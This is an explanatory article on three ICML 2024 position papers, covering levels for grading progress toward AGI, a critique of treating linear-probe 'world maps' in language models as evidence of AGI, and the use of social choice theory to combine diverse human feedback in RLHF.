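# ICML 2024 position papers on AGI, alignment and social choice

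## The position-paper track at ICML 2024 and the ideas its papers build on

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the main annual conferences for artificial intelligence research. In 2024 it opened a separate track for position papers, which argue for what the field should do or believe rather than report new results. Three papers from that first year concern how to judge and steer the most capable AI systems. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, argues that researchers should grade AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, instead of looking for a single line that marks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people at most cognitive tasks. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*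 (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, argues that meaningful patterns inside a model are no evidence of AGI. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who train models on many people's judgments should combine conflicting judgments using social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision.

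### The track and its rules

The programme chairs of ICML 2024, Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), wrote in *ICML 2024*, a post about that year's changes, that as machine learning had grown, many of its most important discussions were taking place outside technical papers. They created the new track to bring those discussions to the conference. Kiri Wagstaff, who chaired the track, sent out the call on 20 December 2023, with a deadline of 1 February. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) suggested ten topics, from copyright in training data to the field's research priorities. They included the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community".

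Three weeks later Wagstaff posted six review criteria. A paper had to state a clear position on a machine-learning topic and support it with reasoning, and with evidence where appropriate. The other four criteria were the significance of the topic, the paper's potential to start a constructive discussion, the clarity of the writing, and the paper's grasp of the relevant literature and events. The criterion on discussion potential included a rule that sets the track apart from most peer review: "The reviewer need not agree with the stated position." Authors with new research but no position to advocate were to submit to the main track.

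The main track, by contrast, required original research with novel results, and reviewers judged those results partly on how objectively the authors had established them. Under ICML's 2024 instructions, main-track reviewers marked each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, which covered its technical claims and experimental method. Reviewers of position papers marked support, significance, discussion, presentation and context, but not soundness, and then gave an overall score out of ten. The instructions told them not to comment on whether they agreed with the position.

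Acceptance therefore means that reviewers found a clear position, competently argued, on a subject worth the conference's time. It does not mean that the position is right, that even one reviewer believed it, or that any experiments in the paper were checked as they would have been in the main track. The instructions gave technical and logical flaws as grounds for rejection, but reviewers had to record them as weak support for the argument. This matters most for Altmeyer and colleagues, who base part of their case on their own experiments.

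ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 75 position papers, less than 3% of the total, beside more than 2,600 papers in the main track. The sheet gives an acceptance rate of 27.5%, and ICML had said in advance that it expected similar rates for the two tracks. Two papers from the new position-paper track won best paper awards. One was by Dora Zhao and colleagues, on what the makers of datasets mean by "diversity" (ICML, *Oral 3E Data and Society*). Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024) won the other for *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, in which they questioned whether a model can count as privacy-preserving if it first learned from text scraped off the web. AIhub (2024), a news site for AI research, interviewed Kamath about the work that August.

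ICML kept the track in 2025 and had made its rules stricter by 2026. The 2026 call requires a section in the body of the paper, headed "Alternative Views", in which the authors respond to at least one credible opposing position. The paper's own position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and the list of criteria has grown to eight, one of which concerns who should do what to bring the proposal about. These rules did not apply in 2024, when authors could choose which objections to address. The 2026 call also requires a title that states the position. Altmeyer's and Conitzer's titles would meet that requirement, but Morris's probably would not, since it names a subject without taking a side.

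The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large annual meeting in the field, opened its own position-paper track in 2025. It defined a position paper as an argument about what should be done, rather than a report of advances already made, in the same words that appear in ICML's 2026 call. The track was far more selective than ICML's. NeurIPS (2025) reported in *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* that it received nearly 700 submissions. After withdrawals and early rejections, the organisers considered 496 papers and accepted 40, about 8%, because they wanted to give each accepted paper more attention. Authors complained that so small a selection left little room for different viewpoints. The organisers stood by their choice for that year but recommended a higher acceptance rate in future. They also acknowledged rejecting some papers of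 high technical merit because these did not suit a broad discussion, so a rejection from that track is weak evidence about the quality of an argument.

### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. The paper is about the arms race that new technologies might set off between roughly equal powers. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as AI that at least matches the human brain in speed and complexity, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. People tire, make mistakes, resist senseless wars and take twenty years to educate, and he thought these limits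 had set the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. He worried that machines able to run a factory or plan a battle would remove them.

Morris and colleagues treat this definition as relying on process, meaning how a machine works inside, because it measures machines against the complexity of the brain. The sentence they quote supports that reading, but in the next two sentences Gubrud wrote that such systems need not follow the model of the brain or be conscious, and that what matters is that they can replace human brains in a range of tasks. The first paper to use the term AGI already contained the view Morris and colleagues prefer, which defines AGI by what a system can do.

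Computer scientists got the term from Shane Legg. He coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives the date as "2002 or so". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, where it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He also thought its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the builders of a program as good at chess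 as Deep Blue. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

People who used the term AGI did not agree on what it meant. The book described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. Morris and colleagues summarise Legg's and Goertzel's usage as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and point out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since any system will solve some kinds of problem better than others. Legg, who helped popularise the term, later co-founded DeepMind and is the last-named author of *Levels of AGI*, which tries to define it more precisely.

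In 2023 the argument turned from future machines to existing ones. Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen co-authors published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*, which claimed that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, showed the first signs of AGI, though not full AGI. Both of the AGI papers at ICML respond to it, in different ways.

Morris and colleagues cite it in their opening paragraph, alongside a forecast that AI will broadly outperform humans within about a decade and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's claim that current language models are already AGIs. Researchers looking at the same systems could reach such different verdicts partly because they had no shared standard for what counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues set out to supply one.

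Altmeyer and colleagues object to the evidence. Their abstract opens by describing conditions in AI research as a "perfect storm" for seeing sparks of AGI that are spurious, by which they mean large commercial stakes, technology that is hard to understand, and the human habit of finding minds and patterns where there are none. Their main example is another paper from 2023, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported finding something like a map of the world inside a language model. They do not rerun the GPT-4 experiments, so a defender of Bubeck could accept all their findings about patterns inside models and still argue from how GPT-4 performed.

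### Training from human feedback and from a constitution

The third paper starts from how developers shape a language model's behaviour. During pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text, most of it from the internet, but it may then produce repetitive or harmful text. Conitzer and colleagues report that in 2024 the leading companies (they name OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to make pretrained models more useful and easier to control.

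In the first step of basic RLHF, people see a prompt and two possible outputs, and choose the one that better meets some criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased. In variants, they rank several outputs or score each one.

Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is usually a neural network, and it assigns every output a single number, r, meant to reflect how much people prefer it. The usual way to connect the numbers with the choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

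P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two outputs have equal rewards, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, it is about 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The method assumes, as Conitzer and colleagues spell out, that there is one true reward function and that people's choices reflect it apart from some random noise. If 60% of the choices favour A and 40% favour B, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is about 0.4. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the outputs nearly equal and wavers between them, or six people in ten firmly prefer A and the other four firmly prefer B. The reward model cannot represent the difference between these cases. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that when the data come from a varied group, RLHF already combines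 people's preferences, but in an opaque or flawed way.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers have to choose the algorithm, how much to limit each adjustment, and whether to collect new comparisons during training. Any mistake in the reward model passes into the finished system, because training maximises the reward model's score. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. This method still learns from the same pooled choices, so disagreement among the people who made them remains a problem.

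In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed a different approach, which they called constitutional AI. The main human contribution is a constitution, a written list of principles for the model's behaviour, and a language model does much of the work that people do in RLHF. To produce examples of good answers, the developers have a model answer a prompt, draw a principle from the list, and ask the model to revise its answer to fit. They repeat this with further principles and keep the final version as training data. To produce comparisons, they give a second model a prompt, some of the principles, and two answers labelled A and B, and record the probability it assigns to each label. They fit a reward model to these probabilities instead of to human choices, and training then continues as in RLHF.

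Anyone can read a constitution, unlike the weights of a reward model. But someone must still decide who has a say in its principles and what to do when those people disagree. Bai and colleagues said they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues think a widely used system needs a more principled method, and they look for one in voting theory.

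## Morris et al.: grading AI systems by performance and generality

### From nine definitions to six principles

Morris and colleagues start with nine existing definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, and use the strengths and weaknesses they find in each to build their own scale.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on what a system achieves, regardless of how it works internally, and that economic value gives researchers something to measure. But artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which people associate with intelligence, have no well-defined economic value. The definition also seems to require that someone deploy the system, and legal or ethical obstacles could prevent deployment even if the system could do the work.

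Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count current language models as AGIs because the models can discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris et al. reply that an AGI needs performance as well as breadth. A model that will attempt any mathematics problem but is not reliably right is general, but it does not perform well enough.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible, general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He proposed five tests, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues agree that AGI should be flexible, which implies that a system can learn new skills. However, the kitchen test requires a robot body, unlike most of the other definitions.

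They draw six principles from the review:

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system need not think as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI.
2. Look at both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. A metacognitive task is about one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
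5. Use tasks with "ecological validity", meaning tasks that resemble what people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than a standard test.
6. Define stages on the path to AGI instead of one endpoint, as engineers have done with the levels of driving automation for cars.

The first principle excludes the most. It sets aside the view that real intelligence requires understanding or experience, on the grounds that scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine and that a machine's effects depend on what it can do. A footnote adds that measures of process may also become useful as researchers get better at interpreting the inner workings of models.

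### The matrix of levels

The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance, and the matrix divides this into just two columns, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Morris and colleagues chose the examples below and describe their placements as approximate.

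| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None at the time |
| 3: Expert | At least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None at the time |
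| 4: Exceptional | At least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None at the time |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI); none at the time |

From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its written English, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To receive a given rating, a general system must perform at that level or higher on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be Superhuman at some of them.

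Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and articles from 2024 use that name. Morris and colleagues later changed it to "Exceptional", the term used in a 2025 paper on AGI safety by Rohin Shah and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind.

Morris and colleagues' rating of ChatGPT dates from September 2023. They judged the best language models of the time Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. The mathematics example is now out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the feats of recent AI systems a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force.

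Rival definitions of AGI also fall at different levels on this scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Emerging AGI, Legg's is closest to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's is closer to Exceptional AGI.

The scale is hard to apply consistently, as the rating of DALL-E 2 shows. Morris and colleagues rate this image generator Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but under their own rule they should compare it with people who can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write prompts that bring out its best work. Their fourth principle, to judge potential, supports the Expert rating, while the fifth supports Competent because it calls for ecologically valid tests, which they want to approximate performance in actual use.

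### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues add six levels of autonomy, because a system's performance and generality do not determine how much people should let it do alone. At Autonomy Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 AI is a tool for minor parts of a task, like a grammar checker. At Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at Level 4 an expert that leads while a person guides it or does some subtasks, and at Level 5 an agent that acts entirely on its own.

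Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible. For example, people can sensibly use AI as a consultant once it is an Emerging AGI or an expert in a narrow field. But they may still choose less autonomy than the system could handle. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners will need one they can drive. Each autonomy level also brings its own risks. One risk of using AI as a consultant is over-trust, because someone who relies on a summary may never find out what it got wrong.

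In 2023 Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical with Exceptional AGI or ASI. AI systems have since done long jobs alone in particular fields. Genewein and colleagues cite one case in which AI found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, yet they consider current models not general enough to be AGI even at the Competent level. Morris and colleagues did write that uneven abilities may allow more autonomy on the tasks a system is best at. This qualification accounts for such cases, but it makes a system's overall level a poor guide to its autonomy, which depends instead on its level at the particular task.

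Morris and colleagues associate extreme risks mainly with the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, and think that below Expert most risks come from how people use AI. But a system rated Emerging overall could be outstanding at chemical engineering, and they warn that developing strong chemistry skills before strong ethical reasoning "may be a dangerous combination". They propose that developers publish each model's mixture of levels, not just its overall rating.

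### How many tasks a level requires

The largest gap in the definition is that it doesn't specify what share counts as "most". Morris and colleagues write that a system that passes the majority of a suitable benchmark at a given level can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have reached that level. A few lines later, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people have gaps in their abilities too. They leave the exact figure as an open research question.

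Suppose a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults on ten tasks: 99, 97, 95, 92, 91, 90, 70, 60, 55 and 20.

- If a level requires more than half the tasks, the system is an Expert AGI, because six scores are 90 or higher.
- If it requires 90% of the tasks, the system is a Competent AGI, because nine scores are 50 or higher.
- If it requires all of them, the score of 20 decides the matter and the system is an Emerging AGI, provided it at least matches an unskilled person on that task.

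The system's rating depends on the threshold, even within the range that Morris and colleagues think likely. With a threshold of 90% of tasks, the system is Competent, but with 95% it is Emerging, because 95% of ten tasks rounds up to all ten. The rating also depends on which tasks are included. Without its weakest task, the system would be Competent even under the strictest rule.

Part of their answer is that testers should keep adding new tasks to a benchmark. If a system keeps passing them, any undiscovered failures are probably too unusual to matter. This is reasonable for unknown failures, but it does not help with a known one, like the score of 20 here.

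### Two columns or five grades

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the matrix a valuable starting point but object to its two columns, because generality comes in degrees. They propose five grades above zero:

- G.1: one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones.
- G.2: a set of related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities.
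- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work.
- G.5: all of them.

On another scale, AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at G.1, Waymo's self-driving cars are at G.2 and ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3. Morris and colleagues would classify both AlphaGo and a self-driving car as narrow.

Morris and colleagues could reply that their definition of generality, as a range of tasks, already allows for degrees, and that only the layout of their table obscures this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five grades do add information about narrow systems. They are less useful for language models, since ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both receive G.3. The grades also leave the counting problem unsolved, because nobody can tell whether a system has reached G.4 without an agreed list of domains.

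Morris et al.'s ratings support their decision to keep autonomy separate from generality. On an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, they put Waymo's cars at 4 and ChatGPT-3.5 at 2, but they rate ChatGPT-3.5 as more general.

### The missing benchmark and the 2026 framework

The most common complaint in 2024 was that nobody could carry out the grading. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* pointed out that the paper named no tasks, did not say how many would separate narrow from general systems, and had no method for establishing human skill levels. Morris replied that choosing the right tasks was "an active area of research", and defended the definition as practical and empirical. The paper explains that developing a benchmark was too complex for one team and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. That is a fair reason for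 not supplying one in 2023, but without it the levels only provided terms for describing AI systems and could not yet be used to measure them.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind began to fill the gap. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, Dafoe and Legg from the earlier paper, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

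In their procedure, testers first give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally keeping the questions private so the answers cannot end up in its training data. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues keep the focus on what a system can do, the emphasis on metacognition and the use of human percentiles, but they compare systems with a different group of people. The 2023 levels would measure a system's programming against adults who can program. The new baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many of them have never programmed, so the median is a much lower bar for specialist skills. The new list of abilities also includes motor control,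 which the third principle had excluded from the requirements.

Burnell and colleagues also drop the levels and instead give each system a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A serious weakness in any one faculty counts against a system's generality, so nobody has to fix a required share of tasks across the whole range. Someone must still combine many task results into one score for each faculty, which is a smaller version of the same problem. The paper mentions simple aggregation and more sophisticated statistical models but doesn't settle on either. Its profiles are of three hypothetical systems.

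Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in existing tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill them, they announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, with two $10,000 prizes for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, zxsimon's winning entry in the executive-functions track. Its games are simple and turn-based, and the rules or the goal may change halfway through. In one, the player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them later. Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote during one game that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, then kept building it. The second set of games, simplified battles between creatures,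 was harder for the models, though all five human testers found the games trivial.

Five testers are far from a representative sample. zxsimon also doubts that such scores carry over to practical work, because Turn Bench does not closely resemble a real job and its results have not been shown to hold when the prompts change. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had told Scientific American that a machine that scores well on an exam designed for people cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do. Morris and colleagues had also warned that psychological tests may not be valid for machines.

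Google DeepMind has since turned to reliability, which Morris and colleagues found lacking in the models of 2023. On 24 November, Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a set of 544 simple, everyday prompts to test whether a model answers them correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that $50,000 in prizes will go to people who find further tasks that the best models fail.

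### A rival measure

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a single score, which neither DeepMind paper does. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests cover ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

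In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4 points to the full 10. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it, stayed at zero. These scores are dated, but the group's website still listed no others in August 2026.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strong abilities hide weak ones. It proposes stricter ways of combining the scores and also applies them to later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, using other benchmarks. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for memory storage. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, however, no ability can earn more than 10 points, so a system cannot reach 100% by making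 up for a missing one. The average can therefore mislead about how far away AGI is, but not about whether a system has met the definition.

A deeper disagreement is over whether a system that uses a workaround has the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test AI systems for the underlying abilities that people have, because a system may get through a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks. Under the first principle of Morris and colleagues, a system that reliably does the task has the capability, however it does it. Burnell and colleagues take a middle position. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, but they acknowledge that a memory test measures something else if the system can look up the answer. Testing whether a system does the job is more useful for deciding whether to use it, while testing separate abilities is more useful for predicting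 where it will fail.

### Use of the levels since 2024

Researchers outside Google DeepMind cite the levels but do not always adopt them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, mentions both the levels and the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. It uses AGI to mean human-level general capability, which it describes as closer to definitions based on economically valuable work.

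The vocabulary has lasted better inside the company, though some terms have changed meaning. Genewein and colleagues, again with Legg as last author, use "AGI" for what Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI. But they require superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, a much higher bar than Morris and colleagues' requirement that it outperform every individual human. One reason for the higher bar is that an AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes a comparison with one person hard to interpret.

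Genewein and colleagues compare the AI system with a group of roughly tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise the human standard would keep rising as people's tools improved, and people could in principle match an ASI by first building one. To be superintelligent, the system must reliably do better than the group in a tenth of the time or less. A system could therefore beat every person alive at every task, and so reach Level 5 of the matrix, without being superintelligent by their definition.

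## Altmeyer et al.: why patterns inside a model are not evidence of AGI

In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark of MIT reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that they could recover the locations of cities and landmarks from inside Llama-2, a language model that Meta had trained to predict text. They concluded that such models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". The first version went viral on X. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, excited readers took it as a sign that language models are more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues coined for systems that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Gary Marcus criticised the paper immediately, and the revised version makes more careful claims.

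### How a linear probe finds a map

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and saved the activations for the last fragment of each name. They then fitted a linear probe for each layer, which is a linear regression that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations. If A is the table of activations and Y the table of true coordinates, the probe is the set of weights W that minimises

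‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the places it is fitted to. On the largest version of Llama-2, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it was not fitted to. It explained only 36% for locations within New York City.

The probe is a separate model that researchers fit using the correct locations. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to locate a place. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out that this does not show that the language model uses the information.

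### Maps, bond yields and birds

Altmeyer and colleagues looked for similar patterns in systems that nobody would call intelligent. They took 4,217 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, all in countries in the top ten of the FIFA football rankings. Each place had ten features, including its coordinates with added noise, and they added 490 columns of random numbers. They passed these data through a small, untrained neural network with random weights. They then fitted a linear probe to the network's activations for 3,374 places and used it to map the remaining 843, which produced a rough but recognisable map.

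Altmeyer et al. then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many related series in a few, to daily yields on US Treasury bonds. The first component followed the average level of yields, and the second followed the gap between long-term and short-term yields, which economists use to predict growth. The method is a fixed calculation that picks out the largest sources of variation in the data, and nobody credits it with understanding the bond market.

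Their third experiment used FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve as "hawkish" (in favour of high interest rates to control inflation), "dovish" or neutral. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes to its activations to predict inflation and bond yields. They compared the results with simple autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own recent values. The probes were not significantly better or worse.

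They then asked whether the inflation probe reflected any understanding of the economy. If it did, they reasoned, it should not react to sentences unrelated to prices. They wrote sentences about rising and falling prices, and matching ones about birds, such as "The number of hawks is at all-time highs". Their baseline was the probe's average prediction for random noise. Predictions were above the baseline for sentences about rising prices and below it for falling prices. Sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds had the same effect, though somewhat less strongly.

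### What the experiments show

The untrained network is only a partial analogy for Llama-2, because its input already contained the coordinates. The noise was equivalent to moving each place by roughly five degrees or less, a small shift on a world map. Llama-2 received only place names, so any link between a name and a location had to come from training. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that its training text probably included coordinates, or words closely correlated with them. That may explain how the model learned the locations, but the map would still come from training, not from random weights. An untrained copy of Llama-2 given the same place names would be a closer comparison, but neither paper reports one. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes worked better on larger models, and much better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, a family of models trained on far less text.

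Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the model might represent only which country a place is in, since the probe could then produce a plausible map by learning where each country lies. They refitted the probe many times, leaving out one country each time, and measured how that country's places ranked by distance from their true positions, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right spot. They called this weak evidence that the model represents geography itself, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of simpler features could still explain the result. When they left out boroughs of New York, the error was 0.43, not much better than chance.

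Their best evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity and seeing how its predictions change. In a smaller version of Llama-2, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and ended with "was written in 19", then held the neuron's activity at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for all three works they tried. They also switched off one neuron linked to location, and several of the predictions that worsened most were ones where the next word should have been "Europe".

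None of Altmeyer and colleagues' experiments tests whether a model's output depends on a representation inside it. Reading a map from a random network with a probe doesn't show whether anything in the network depends on the map. The neuron experiment does show that the model's output depends on a representation of time, but it covers one neuron and three works, and a model can use dates to complete a sentence without being close to AGI.

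The bird test also has weaknesses. Each category had only about ten sentences. Altmeyer and colleagues wrote the first five and picked the rest from a ChatGPT-generated list, which they had sorted by the probe's own predictions. Sentences chosen this way can show that misleading sentences exist, but not how common they are. Altmeyer and colleagues concede that the sample is too small to establish statistical significance, but argue that a few clear counterexamples are enough to cast doubt. All the sentences about rising numbers also concern hawks, and all those about falling numbers concern doves. The model may have learned from ordinary text that these words relate to monetary policy, although that would be a shallow association too.

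More fundamentally, the test examines the probe more than the model. The researchers fitted the probe only to statements from the Federal Reserve, so it never learned to ignore birds, and in those statements a general signal for "something is rising" would predict inflation fairly well. The model might still distinguish birds from prices in some other part of its activations. The researchers could check this by fitting a second probe to tell the two topics apart. The experiments therefore support the claim in the paper's title, that such patterns are no basis for announcing AGI, but they do not show that the models lack understanding.

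Gurnee and Tegmark had not claimed AGI either. In their revised paper, they write that maps of space and time are not in themselves a causal model of the world, and that they "conjecture, but do not show" that such a model builds on them. Altmeyer and colleagues' criticism applies better to the public reaction than to the paper.

### Human bias and the burden of proof

The rest of the argument is about why people make this mistake. Altmeyer and colleagues review evidence that people see meaningful patterns in random data, even when they are trained in statistics. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched simple shapes move and described human-like stories. When a technology is hard to understand, people tend to explain it by analogy with themselves, especially if they feel pressure to seem competent with it. Altmeyer and colleagues think AI experts are under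 such pressure too, because their careers depend on publications and citations.

They also describe a form of confirmation bias in which researchers ask how well a result fits their hypothesis, but not how likely the same result would be if the hypothesis were false. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

odds of AGI after the result = odds before × P(result if AGI) / P(result if not AGI)

If probes find maps in almost any system that has processed geographical data, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

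Altmeyer and colleagues recommend that researchers discuss the risk of human bias when they interpret results, draw no conclusions about AGI without strong hypothesis tests, and agree on more precise definitions, with room for outside auditors. They also want the field to credit people for work such as finding errors, as open-source software projects do, instead of rewarding only authorship. They treat AGI as the alternative hypothesis until a claim of AGI passes a strong test, so the burden of proof is on whoever makes the claim.

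This is a sensible default for such a large claim. However, the null hypothesis Altmeyer et al. propose, that a system's outputs merely result from an algorithm combining qualities of its training data, could also be true of an AGI. A system might match people at most cognitive tasks because it combines what it learned from data very well. A usable test needs a null hypothesis about performance, for example that the system falls below the median skilled adult on most of a fixed list of tasks. The evidence about bias gives reasons to check claims of AGI carefully, but it cannot show that any particular claim is false, and sceptics are prone to confirmation bias too.

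### Agreement and disagreement with Morris et al.

Altmeyer and colleagues use a null hypothesis about performance, which brings them close to Morris and colleagues, whose levels compare systems with skilled adults. Both groups want precise definitions and a measurement process open to people outside one laboratory. Neither accepts probe results alone as evidence of AGI, but their reasons differ. Altmeyer and colleagues reject them as weak evidence, while Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it works, so a map inside Llama-2 would count only if it helped the model do something.

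Altmeyer and colleagues differ from Morris and colleagues on labels. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" based on their own judgment of its abilities, not a benchmark. By Altmeyer and colleagues' standard, this is an AGI claim without a strong test. Morris and colleagues could answer that "Emerging" is only the lowest level for an AI system on their scale, which works for readers who know the scale. But Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that technical terms such as "intelligence" and "learning" suggest something more human to the public, and a label containing "AGI" is likely to have the same effect.

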